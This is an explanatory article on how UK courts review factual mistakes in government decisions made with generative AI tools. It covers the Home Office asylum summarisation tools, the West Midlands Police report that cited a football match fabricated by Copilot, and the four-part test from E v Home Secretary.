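# Judicial review of factual errors in AI-assisted government decisions

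## What judicial review is and where AI enters a government decision

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. In the United Kingdom it is the usual way to challenge a government decision when the law gives no right of appeal. Judges mostly leave the facts to the official who made the decision, which limits the use of judicial review against factual mistakes. Officials now use generative tools, software built on a language model that writes new text instead of retrieving existing text. Some of that text is false, so the limit matters more than it did before.

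In an invented case, Mrs Shah, who has a spinal condition, applies to her council for a disabled parking badge and sends in sixty pages of medical records. A generative AI tool summarises them in one page. The official reads in the summary that an occupational therapist watched Mrs Shah walk 400 metres without help in March, but no such assessment took place. The official refuses the application without opening the records. The refusal letter gives the reason that the medical evidence does not show enough difficulty in walking, and does not mention AI.

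Mrs Shah would need to discover the false sentence, prove that it is false and persuade a court to set the refusal aside. The first step is harder than it may seem, because she has no particular reason to suspect that software was involved. Real applicants are in the same position. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office uses two generative tools in every asylum decision and does not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case.

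### The procedure in England and Wales

Most judicial review claims go to the Administrative Court, part of the High Court, under Part 54 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Rule 54.1 defines a judicial review claim as one to review the lawfulness of an enactment, or of a decision, action or failure to act in the exercise of a public function. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, the claimant challenges the way the public body reached its decision, not the rights and wrongs of the conclusion. A public body that loses may therefore make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

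Anyone who sues needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025), people whose legal rights a decision directly and adversely affects will generally have one, so Mrs Shah qualifies. A charity with real expertise in the subject can sometimes sue in the public interest, though the court may turn it away if someone directly affected is better placed to bring the claim. Charities could be useful here because an adviser who sees two hundred refusal letters may notice a pattern that no single applicant could.

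Judicial review is also a last resort. Public Law Project's *An introduction to judicial review* lists the other routes: complaints procedures, ombudsmen, a review by the public body itself, and appeals to a tribunal where the law provides one. The Law Society Gazette's *What is judicial review and what is it for?* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's ruling in McAleenon (2024) that a court may refuse to let a claim start, or refuse a remedy, if the claimant failed to use a suitable alternative. No tribunal hears appeals against a refusal like Mrs Shah's, so she would ask the council to reconsider. A second official who read all sixty pages would probably correct the error more cheaply than any court, without anyone having to find out why the first official made it.

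If that fails, she needs the court's permission before a judge will hear the claim in full. She must show an arguable ground with a realistic prospect of success, according to Chambers and Partners' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025). The court must also refuse permission if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error, unless there is an exceptional public interest in the claim. If the judge refuses permission on the papers, the claimant can ask within seven days for a hearing, unless the judge has recorded that the claim is totally without merit.

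The claimant may have to persuade a judge that she has an arguable case before she sees the fullest account of what the council's official did, because the council has until 35 days after the order giving permission to serve its detailed grounds and written evidence. Before then, she has the council's reply to her pre-action letter, which can include requests for information, and the summary of grounds that the council must file within 21 days after she serves the claim.

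She would also be joining a growing queue, and AI may be part of the reason. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 3,647 applications in 2025 and 2,630 in the first six months of 2026. Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court, told a meeting of court users in June 2026 that he suspects people without lawyers are now filing claims with the help of AI. This remains a suspicion, since caseloads change for many reasons. The court is under pressure whatever the cause. Electronic Immigration Network's *Administrative Court publishes 2026 judicial review guide* describes a new practice under which, from 19 October 2026, staff and judges decide whether a case is urgent solely from what the applicant has written on the face of the form.

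The time limit may be the hardest part of the procedure for claims about AI errors. A claimant must file promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds first arose. In most planning cases the limit is six weeks. In the HyNot case, which Local Government Lawyer's *Promptness in bringing judicial review claims* discusses, the High Court called the three months "a backstop, not a target". The period starts on the day of the decision, even if the claimant hears of it later. Judges can extend it, and not knowing about the decision may be a good reason for delay if the claimant acts quickly after learning of it.

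But Mrs Shah knew about the decision at once, though not about the summary. In Surrey County Council v R (BC) (2025), which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary cites in its guide, the Court of Appeal held that claimants cannot justify delay by pointing to further information from the public body that might improve their grounds. She could answer that she had no ground to improve until she saw the summary. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. She has some support from *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers by Lord Sales, a Justice of the Supreme Court. He warned that the usual time limit could create "near-insuperable impediments" for people challenging opaque automated systems, and urged courts to extend it more readily in such cases. However, the Administrative Court must follow the Court of Appeal's ruling and is not bound by the lecture.

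### The grounds, and why judges leave the facts alone

To win at the full hearing, a claimant must show a recognised legal wrong. The traditional grounds are illegality, irrationality and unfairness. A council acts illegally if it exceeds its powers or misreads the law that governs them. A decision is irrational if it is so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it, which courts seldom find. Unfairness concerns the process, and the Institute for Government gives the examples of a biased decision-maker and one who should have let a person make representations but did not. Breach of human rights is a further ground. In R (EXR) v Home Secretary (2026), Mr Justice Fordham restated the traditional grounds, saying that decisions must be "legal, reasonable and fair" (quoted by the barrister James Goudie in *Judicial Review*, 2026).

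Mrs Shah's complaint does not fit easily under any of these, because it is essentially that the council got something wrong. Judges have a constitutional reason to avoid such complaints, because Parliament gave the council, not the court, the job of deciding who qualifies for a badge. Fordham explains that on such questions the court allows a margin for error and normally judges reasonableness by the evidence the public authority had at the time.

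There is also a practical reason. As Sales describes the procedure, judicial review ordinarily runs on written statements, without oral evidence or orders to disclose documents. A judge who has two conflicting statements and has heard neither witness is poorly placed to choose between them.

The rule has exceptions. Some facts must exist before a public body has a power. Lawyers call these precedent facts, and the court decides them for itself. Whether a young person is a child is the standard example, and it was the issue in EXR. Fordham also briefly mentions material error of an established fact, the ground that matters most for AI errors. Lawyers usually call it mistake of fact, and it covers some factual errors that made a decision unfair.

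### Review and appeal

An appeal on the facts is different from judicial review, and usually better for someone harmed by a false summary. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals about welfare benefits, asylum and many other matters, can look at the evidence itself and reach its own conclusion. The appellant has to show what the truth is, so it hardly matters how the official came to believe something else or whether software played a part. In judicial review, which the Legal Action Group calls a supervisory jurisdiction, the judge decides whether a public law wrong undermines the decision, not whether the decision was right.

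An appeal on a point of law falls between the two. Someone who loses in the First-tier Tribunal can usually appeal to the Upper Tribunal, and then to the Court of Appeal, but only by showing that the tribunal below made a legal error. International Business Times UK's *Iranian Woman Wins Fresh UK Asylum Hearing* (2026) reports an example from November 2026. The first judge had disbelieved an Iranian woman's account of the films she had made. The Upper Tribunal found flaws in that judge's reasoning, and she will have a new hearing, where she must still prove her case.

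Much of the English law on factual error comes from appeals of this middle kind, including the leading case, E v Home Secretary (2004). The Court of Appeal was hearing asylum cases in which it could correct only errors of law, so it had to explain how a mistake of fact could count as one. That explanation also applies to judicial review, because courts recognise nearly the same legal errors in both procedures.

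A person can have an appeal and a judicial review under way at the same time. In *JR-2025-LON-003693*, Upper Tribunal Judge Blundell (2026) ruled on a Syrian man's judicial review of the Home Office's refusal to consider him for permission to stay as a victim of trafficking, while his appeal against the refusal of asylum was waiting in the First-tier Tribunal. The Upper Tribunal hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, and since November 2013 it has also heard most judicial reviews of immigration and asylum decisions, in place of the Administrative Court.

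The account above covers England and Wales. A claimant in Scotland petitions the Court of Session, and one in Northern Ireland applies to the High Court in Belfast, where permission is still called "leave". The grounds for review are broadly similar in all three jurisdictions.

### Where a tool enters the decision

Only some uses of AI in government raise the problem in Mrs Shah's case. Sales distinguishes systems with a human "in the loop", where AI helps an official who actively decides, from systems where the human is out of the loop or oversees the system without taking part in individual cases. Before accuracy is considered, full automation raises the question of whether the public body has the power to decide in that way. Parliament normally gives a power to a particular person or body. Under the Carltona principle, civil servants may use a minister's power on the minister's behalf,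 but Sales warns against assuming that the principle also covers software.

An AI-assisted decision is one that an official makes after using a tool's output. The official's power to decide is seldom in doubt, and the dispute is about what the official relied on. The line between assisted and automated decisions can blur. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen nominally makes the decision, but courts have long objected to decision-makers who rubber-stamp someone else's advice. Sales would expect the official to show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the result, and attention to all the relevant data.

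An AI tool can enter a decision as early as intake, when it sorts applications before anyone has read them. Sales gives the example of an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which universal credit claims to investigate. An error at this stage may never appear on the file as a statement that someone could show to be false, but it affects who looks at the application and how suspiciously.

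Summaries of evidence are more dangerous, because the official may read the summary in place of the evidence. Mrs Shah's application went wrong at this step, and she will not normally see the faulty summary. Policy search carries a similar risk. The official asks about the department's guidance and the tool writes an answer. If that answer misstates the guidance, the official may apply a rule that does not exist.

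The last point at which AI enters a decision is the drafting of reasons. This is the only one of these uses whose output routinely reaches the applicant, so it gives her the best chance of spotting a mistake. But a false sentence in a decision letter leaves it unclear whether the mistake affected the decision. The official may have believed the sentence when deciding, or may have decided on other grounds and then sent out the tool's draft without checking it. A public body facing a challenge will be tempted to give the second explanation. Courts are suspicious of reasons given after the decision, as Sales notes, but they do not always reject them.

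### Errors of fact, law, judgment and prediction

A court's response to a false output depends heavily on the kind of error it caused. Whether the therapist's assessment took place in March is a question of fact, which the therapist's records would probably settle.

Suppose instead that a policy search tool had given the official an answer that limited badges to people who cannot walk at all, when the rules also cover people who walk with very considerable difficulty. That would be an error of law. The claimant would then have a much stronger case, because the court decides for itself what the rules mean, without deferring to the council.

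Questions of judgment are for the council to decide. Sales gives the example of whether a person is "of good character", on which two careful officials might read the same file and disagree. A court will intervene only if the council's conclusion or reasoning was unreasonable. An AI tool that describes an applicant as untrustworthy may be unfair to them without making a claim that evidence could disprove.

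It is even harder to prove that a prediction was mistaken. The Home Office used to run a tool that gave visa applicants a risk rating. If an applicant with a high rating later visited Britain and went home on time, that would not prove the rating was wrong when it was given, just as a dry afternoon does not disprove a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain. A challenger would have to attack the data or method behind the rating.

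Real decisions mix fact and judgment. The council's view that Mrs Shah does not have enough difficulty walking is a judgment, and a challenge would fail if she only disagreed with it. But that judgment rests on a fact, the 400-metre walk, and her lawyer would first have to separate the fact from the judgment.

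## How generative tools put false facts into decisions

The 400-metre walk got into Mrs Shah's file because a language model produces text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the instructions, the medical records and the summary so far. The likely continuation is usually true, because the records point strongly towards it, but nothing in that process checks the finished sentence against the records. Applications for disabled badges often include a walking assessment, so a sentence about one can be a likely continuation even if the applicant never had one.

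### Four kinds of error

A fabricated source is a document, event or authority that does not exist but that a tool presents as real. The therapist's assessment looks like good evidence to the official because it includes a month and a distance and is attributed to a professional, and people tend to trust detail. A fabricated source is also the easiest error to prove, because anyone who looks for the assessment in the sixty pages will not find it.

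In a distortion, the source exists but the summary changes something in it, such as a date, a number, a "not" or the speaker. Suppose Mrs Shah's consultant had written that she could not walk 400 metres without help, and the summary left out the "not". An official who checked would find a letter from the right consultant with the right distance in it, and might stop there. Asylum interviews give a tool many chances to mix up who said what, because the transcript alternates between the official's questions and the claimant's answers. If the official asks whether the claimant went home in 2021 and she replies that her sister did, the tool may write that the claimant went home. Officials decide whether to believe a claimant partly by comparing her accounts with each other, so the tool's error can make her seem to have contradicted herself.

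A tool can also make a false inference by adding a conclusion that the source does not support. For example, the records mention that Mrs Shah has a dog, and the tool writes that she walks it every day. Or nobody asked a claimant about the police, and the tool writes that the claimant did not report the attack. A false inference is harder to spot than a fabricated source because the underlying fact is correct, and the official may well have drawn the same conclusion.

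Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing in the summary looks wrong. Every summary leaves out most of its source, which is a fault only when the missing material matters. If the summary of Mrs Shah's records skips the one letter describing her bad days, the official will be badly misinformed even if every sentence in it is true. Only Mrs Shah, who knows about the letter, would notice that it is missing, and she does not see the summary.

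### The Home Office's two tools

Some of the best British evidence on how often these errors occur comes from asylum casework. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool takes the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and writes a short summary for the caseworker who will decide the claim. Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot. The caseworker asks about conditions in a country, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the department's country policy notes. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that these notes are already summaries. A detail can therefore be lost when the notes are written or when the tool summarises them.

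According to documents that Open Rights Group obtained, both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model". The Home Office has not entered either tool on the government's public register of algorithms.

All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The summarisation tool followed in April 2026, probably in the last days of the month. On 20 April, the minister then responsible, Alex Norris (2026), said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the department had not yet rolled it out. A claimant cannot safely assume that an earlier decision was made without these tools, because the Home Office used both on real cases in its 2024 pilots, and a few caseworkers were using the summaries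 in the summer of 2025.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the department tried the summaries in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In the first eight weeks, from May to June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the summaries and 15 did not. In a second round that autumn, 45 had them and 15 did not. The caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases and the others logged 95. The policy search pilot ran from October to December 2024 in two different units, where 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 worked without it.

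Caseworkers who had a summary reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average. Policy search saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures come from the caseworkers' own records.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9 per cent they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. Even so, 23 per cent of the caseworkers who answered a survey were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Ministers and campaigners have both repeated that figure, but it represents only six people, because just 26 of the 60 caseworkers replied. Policy search did better in its own survey, in which 79 per cent of the 39 who replied were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately.

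To see whether the tool affected decisions, Home Office reviewers checked a sample from each group. They approved a similar share of both and did not trace any of the failed decisions to the tool. The department concluded that the summaries neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. This is weak reassurance about live use, because specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to do harm. The Home Office then gave caseworkers the tool without this full human check, though it did call for monitoring and a larger evaluation after any full rollout.

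### What the live checks found

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the results from the campaign group's full report. In the first review, 22 per cent of the summaries failed, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed it. Illingworth, who read one of the Home Office's disclosures, gives the counts behind the 22 per cent as 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries without a stated result. Excluding those 19 raises the failure rate to 24 per cent.

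If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate across all summaries probably lies between 17 and 28 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If they started with summaries that already looked doubtful, the true rate would be lower. The 30 that failed the second review are 15 per cent of the sample, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 20 per cent.

Open Rights Group stresses that the Home Office checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. This percentage is an estimate, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth reached much the same percentage by assuming a total of about 70,000 summaries, which is the department's average of 17,515 cases a month multiplied by four. A sample's precision depends almost entirely on how many items it contains, so the small percentage does not make the failure rate unreliable.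 But checking so few summaries protects hardly anyone. The specialists caught 45 failures, while about 15,500 summaries would fail if the 22 per cent rate held across all 70,000.

The rise in the failure rate from 9 per cent in the pilot to 22 per cent in live checks is not good evidence that the tool has got worse, because the two tests differ. The pilot's specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or incomplete. In live checks, according to the Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if the reviewer finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. The live test is stricter in that a summary can fail for not being useful, but more lenient in that a low score for leaving out the most important facts cannot by itself make a summary fail.

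The failure rate does not show how many decisions were unlawful. A summary may fail because it is useless, without containing anything false. A false statement may concern something that did not matter to the claim, or the caseworker may have read the transcript and noticed the error. None of these cases would involve a material mistake, meaning one that played a real part in the reasoning. But a summary that passed may have led to one. A single wrong date might not bring the consistency score down to 2, but it could still be why the caseworker disbelieved the claimant.

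Less is known about the policy search tool. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the tool has no equivalent programme of checks, and that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had stopped. The Home Office plans no independent audit of either tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector may look into both tools, since he has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

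GPT-4o is now far behind the best available models, so a newer one might do better, but the improvement may be uneven. When Illingworth tried four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, they no longer made outright errors but still left out information. His test was small, and it involved answering questions rather than summarising interviews. If summaries follow the same pattern, a better model would mostly remove the errors that officials and claimants find easiest to catch.

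### How often officials get it wrong without AI

The failure rate should be compared with human performance, and asylum decisions were poor before the summaries arrived. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, used the Home Office's own quality scores for 3,040 decisions sampled in the year to October 2025. He found that 54 per cent were satisfactory, 40 per cent were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 6 per cent were both unsatisfactory and wrong. The Home Office's analysis of the same period put the satisfactory share at 62 per cent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

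These were mostly human errors. Policy search was not available to all units until July 2025, and only 6 of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey question that summer had used the summarisation tool. The inspectors also read case files and found that some officials had not explored important facts in the interview, or had recorded and assessed them badly.

The tool's 22 per cent failure rate and the officials' 46 per cent unsatisfactory rate do not show that the tool is more reliable, because a decision involves far more than a summary and so offers more ways to fail. A fair test would have officials and the tool summarise the same transcripts, with reviewers who did not know which had written each summary, but the published evaluation contains no such test. In Tuckett's figures, for every decision that the reviewers thought wrong, more than six had serious flaws but a correct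 outcome. Something similar is probably true of faulty summaries.

### Why officials miss the errors

People tend to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Officials can show this bias without being lazy or believing that the machine is infallible. If a tool's summaries were right in the last thirty cases, an official has a sensible reason to check the next one less carefully. And when the writing is fluent and confident throughout, the official can't tell from the style which sentence is wrong.

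The Home Office responds that a human decides every claim. Bot Mutiny reports that a Home Office spokesperson said in October 2026 that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation. In a second answer headed *Asylum*, Norris (2026) told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. If they do, they have a good chance of catching a false statement.

The rules require caseworkers to read the whole transcript, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says that nobody requires them to verify the tool's output against the original material. A caseworker may therefore read the whole transcript without checking the summary against it line by line. The order of reading also matters. A caseworker who has just read in a summary that the claimant went home in 2021 will read an ambiguous answer on page 31 of the transcript with that in mind.

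Caseworkers also probably could not save 23 minutes on a transcript if they read all of it. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record, which is probably too strong. In the inspectors' survey, 73 per cent of caseworkers said that they always or often worked under an arrangement in which the same official interviews the claimant and decides the claim. That official heard the evidence in person and may need the summary only as a reminder, which is how caseworkers in the pilot described it. Illingworth's argument is stronger when the official deciding the claim did not attend the interview.

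The summaries in the pilot were harder to check because they did not show where each statement came from. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice later. Without references, an official who doubts one sentence may have to search 50 pages to check it. Some of the caseworkers interviewed in the pilot said they saved little time for this reason. Officials therefore save more time with the tool if they do less checking. According to Open Rights Group, one caseworker in the pilot told the department that missing references also added to the work of checking in policy search.

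Caseworkers have little time for this. Tuckett's survey found that 84 per cent thought senior managers put quantity of output ahead of quality, and 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. Only about a quarter said they regularly met them.

The pilot checked for over-reliance only by interviewing caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people are seldom aware of their own automation bias. The department's feedback inbox is more worrying. Illingworth found that caseworkers used it to report seven problems in four months, when thousands of summaries may have been bad enough to fail a check. He rightly warns that voluntary reporting always undercounts. Many caseworkers may have noticed a bad summary, ignored it and got on with the case. But the inbox reports give the Home Office no reason to be confident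 that caseworkers are noticing bad summaries.

In the survey, 38 of the 252 caseworkers said they had used an AI tool other than the two official ones. Tuckett's inspectors also found evidence that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. As far as its published checks show, nobody at the Home Office samples the output of these other tools for accuracy, and a claimant who asked only about the two official tools would not learn that another had been used.

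### The match that never took place

Copilot was also the source of the best-known fabricated fact in a British public decision. On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters, after the city's safety advisory group, which advises on the risks of public events, recommended that they get no tickets. West Midlands Police had supplied the risk assessment. In a written report to the group dated 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

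Sir Andy Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, investigated for the Home Secretary. Cooke writes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to the Home Affairs Committee of the House of Commons on 6 January 2026. Another interviewee from the force told inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford, who had earlier blamed a Google search, then admitted to MPs that Copilot was the source (Inside World Football, *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*). By August 2026 the police watchdog was investigating him over the ban, including the reference to the match (The Jewish Chronicle, *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated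 for 'gross misconduct'*, 2026).

An inspectorate needed about 200 documents and 20 interviews to establish where one sentence came from, and the head of the organisation had given Parliament the wrong answer. An ordinary claimant has no comparable powers, but she could have proved the sentence false by looking up the fixtures, without knowing anything about Copilot.

The police could have done the same. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, so the force had not properly validated it. He also thought that confirmation bias had affected the assessment, with officers giving too much weight to whatever fitted their existing view of the Maccabi fans. The Home Affairs Committee also found that the police readily accepted evidence that matched their assumptions, according to The Jerusalem Post. Automation bias and confirmation bias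 can reinforce each other, because an official is least likely to check a machine's answer when it is the one she expected.

Most of the errors that Cooke listed had no known connection with AI. The police wrote that the Dutch authorities had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and that the figure of 5,000 was for a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The only person known to have gone into the water was a Maccabi fan, whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal. Generative tools also produce wrong numbers and reversals of who did what to whom, but people seem to have made these errors without AI, so the report would have been badly wrong even without Copilot.

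It is uncertain how much the invented match mattered. The safety advisory group first recommended the ban on 16 October, eight days before the match appeared in the written report, and the police did not mention it in their briefing that day. Cooke believed the commanders would already have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose to recommend a ban, but his letter does not give the date of the Copilot search. The match could have influenced the group's meeting on 24 October, because the chair had said the group would rely on the report to reconsider the question from the start. But the group also had other reasons for a ban, including the risk of protests and the exaggerated account of Amsterdam.

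## The UK test for a mistake of fact

To rely on mistake of fact, a claimant must meet the four conditions that the Court of Appeal set in E v Home Secretary in 2004. A false statement in an official's papers, such as a reference to a football match that never took place, does not by itself make the decision unlawful. The conditions predate generative AI tools, and the cases that explain them concern tribunals, ministers and parole panels.

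### How the courts came to review facts

Judges have long been more willing to correct officials' errors of law than their errors of fact. In Anisminic (1968), the House of Lords, then the highest court, opened almost every error of law to review. *Errors of law and control of fact-finding* (Oxford University Press) quotes Lord Diplock, who later called the case a "break-through". Nothing comparable happened for errors of fact. According to *Judicial Review of the First-tier Tribunal* (Administrative Court Blog, 2025), the usual reason is that whoever is closest "to the ground" can best gather and weigh the evidence. The House of Lords limited review of facts most strictly in Puhlhofer (1986), in which a council did not accept that a family living in one room of a guest house was homeless. The Lords told judges to leave the existence of a fact to the public body unless the body was obviously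 acting perversely.

In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Lord Justice Carnwath (2004) reviewed the authorities and found that eminent judges had disagreed about when courts could review mistakes of fact. In 1987, Lord Justice Watkins had allowed only three exceptions to the rule against reviewing facts. A court could intervene if the public body's power depended on the fact, if the fact was the only evidence for the decision, or if the body had to take it into account. Lord Justice Scarman had gone further in the Tameside case (1976), in which a minister tried to stop a council from abandoning a plan for comprehensive schools. Scarman thought the minister had misunderstood the professional advice available to the council, and said courts could review a decision for "misunderstanding or ignorance of an established and relevant fact".

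Meanwhile, judges in planning cases had been quashing decisions for factual mistakes without much theory. In Simplex (1988), a minister refused permission to build partly because he thought the council had studied whether the site should be in the green belt. The study was about how to use land already in the green belt, and the Court of Appeal quashed his decision. Carnwath concluded that doubts about the principle had not stopped judges from acting when justice required it.

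### E v Home Secretary

E and R, the two asylum seekers in the case, had lost their appeals because a tribunal saw little danger in their home countries. E was an Egyptian who had never lived in Egypt and who sympathised with the Muslim Brotherhood. The tribunal thought the Egyptian authorities had arrested members of the group in 2000 because of that year's elections and had soon released most of them. R was an Afghan who had converted from Islam to Christianity. The tribunal saw no credible evidence that converts were still at risk after the fall of the Taliban.

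Both men waited months after their hearings for a decision. By the time the decisions came out, Human Rights Watch had reported hundreds of arrests in Egypt during 2002, mostly of alleged Brotherhood members. A new Home Office report on Afghanistan recorded a United Nations warning that converts still faced a serious risk of persecution. The tribunal refused to consider the two documents because nobody had produced them at the hearings.

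The men could appeal further only on a question of law, and the Court of Appeal had given conflicting decisions on whether new evidence of a factual mistake could raise one. In Kibiti (2000), it refused to consider an expert's report on the Congo, reasoning that material the tribunal never had could not show that the tribunal had made a legal error. In Khan (2003), a tribunal had thought a Bangladeshi man was at no serious risk of arrest, but the court learned that he had already been sentenced to ten years in prison in Bangladesh. The court sent the case back, and Lord Justice May said he was "personally untroubled" about the precise legal basis for doing so. Carnwath, who had also sat in Khan, had to identify that basis in E.

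The other grounds of judicial review often do not cover a mistake of fact. Failing to consider something relevant is unlawful only if the statute, expressly or by implication, requires the official to consider it, and few statutes require anyone to consider whether a particular study exists. Inadequate reasons do not explain the cases on mistake of fact either, because reasons can be clear and still reveal a mistake. A court also cannot usually find that a decision had no evidence behind it, because most mistaken decisions have some.

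Carnwath relied on a 1999 House of Lords decision, R v Criminal Injuries Compensation Board, ex parte A. A woman had claimed compensation, saying that a burglar had raped her. A police doctor examined her five days after the burglary and made findings that supported part of her account. Nobody gave the board the doctor's report, and police witnesses left the impression that the medical evidence did not help her. She had not asked for the report because she had been told that the police would produce their own statements. The House of Lords quashed the board's decision as unfair without needing to find anyone at fault.

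Carnwath reasoned that a mistake of fact can likewise deprive someone of "a fair crack of the whip", and that such unfairness is an error of law. He set out four ordinary requirements, which he did not intend as a precise code:

1. The decision-maker made a mistake about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on a point was available.
2. The fact was established, meaning that it was uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
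3. Neither the claimant nor the claimant's advisers were responsible for the mistake.
4. The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

He recognised the ground "at least" where both sides share an interest in the correct result, as they do in asylum and planning cases. Local Government Lawyer notes that courts have since applied the test inside and outside immigration law. Claimants still rarely win on it. Marlow and Brasted (2010), in *Matters of fact*, called a 2009 planning decision a rare example, and Whipple (2023), in *Shahanas Kanhirakandan v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*, described the ground as "rare but accepted".

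### An existing fact

A 2026 planning dispute tested whether the fact must exist when the official decides. An inspector had allowed about 315 homes at Old Sarum Airfield in Wiltshire, largely because the developer would have to restore a First World War hangar. Eight days after his decision, the hangar caught fire. Wiltshire Council argued that the inspector had been mistaken about the building's condition when he decided, and that the fire had happened within the six weeks allowed for a challenge.

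In *Wiltshire Council v Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026), Mrs Justice Lang rejected the argument. The inspector had been right about the hangar when he decided, and a later event "cannot retrospectively render a lawful decision unlawful". The date of the fire was a matter of chance, and she could see no fair way to distinguish a fire just inside the six weeks from one just outside. In E's and R's cases, by contrast, the arrests and the United Nations' warning came before the tribunal issued its decisions.

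Later events can matter if the public body has a continuing duty to keep its decision under review. The council relied on Launder (1997), in which the House of Lords looked at recent developments in Hong Kong before ruling on an extradition. Lang distinguished that case because the Home Secretary had to keep the extradition under review until the man left the country, while the planning inspector had no further role after making his decision. She also noted that in human rights claims the court can look beyond the evidence the decision-maker had.

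The relevant fact can be the existence of an opinion or a piece of evidence, as well as an event. Scarman's examples in Tameside included the existence of a respectable body of expert opinion. In the compensation case, the board was mistaken about the medical evidence. The doctor's report indisputably existed, although it did not prove that the woman had been raped.

The Court of Appeal drew the same distinction in Whipple's case, Kanhirakandan. The Home Office accused an Indian man of supporting earlier immigration applications with sham earnings from a company, Iwin Technologies. In 2017 he lost a judicial review in which the Home Office produced a forensic accountant's evidence about the company. Two years later, in a new appeal, the Home Office forgot to produce any of that evidence, and the judge called the accusation an "unsubstantiated assertion". The man argued that his honesty was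 in dispute and so could not be an established fact. The Court of Appeal agreed that the evidence did not settle whether he was honest, but held that the judge had been mistaken about a different fact, the existence of the evidence.

### An established fact

Ryan Halliday had an unusually clear case. In July 2025 the Parole Board refused to release him from a life sentence for firearms offences. The panel wrongly believed that he had committed serious offences while on licence (released under supervision). It also held against him a prison disciplinary finding that he had overturned on appeal. Solicitors Journal's *R (Halliday) v Parole Board* reports that Judge Charman found all four conditions met and quashed the refusal. According to Solicitor News' *Judge overturns Parole Board decision after key mistakes exposed* (2026), the judge considered both mistakes objectively verifiable. They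 could be checked against Halliday's criminal record and the result of his disciplinary appeal, without anyone having to judge a witness.

Witnesses' accounts are much less likely to meet the E test. In Shaheen (2005), the Court of Appeal considered the test in a case where a wife and her brother contradicted the account her husband had given. A judge with only their written statements would find it hard to call either account uncontentious.

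The facts of CHD v Defence Secretary (2026) fall between Halliday's and Mrs Shaheen's, which are far apart. CHD, an Afghan whom the Taliban had tortured, was in hiding in Afghanistan. He had worked as a logistics officer for an Afghan organisation that promoted the rule of law and that Britain helped fund. He could qualify for relocation to Britain only if his work had made a real contribution to the UK's national security objectives in Afghanistan. Officials refused him in June 2025, partly because they thought a working justice system had not been one of those objectives.

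The Ministry of Defence said that identifying national security objectives was a matter of evaluation, so the court should intervene only if the officials' view was unreasonable. A remark by Mr Justice Garnham in a 2025 case supported this view. Mr Justice Saini (2026) disagreed in *CHD, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Defence*. He accepted that courts should defer to ministers choosing the country's objectives, but these officials were looking back at a choice ministers had already made. What ministers had chosen was a fact with "a single right answer", and the government has no "discretion to define the past".

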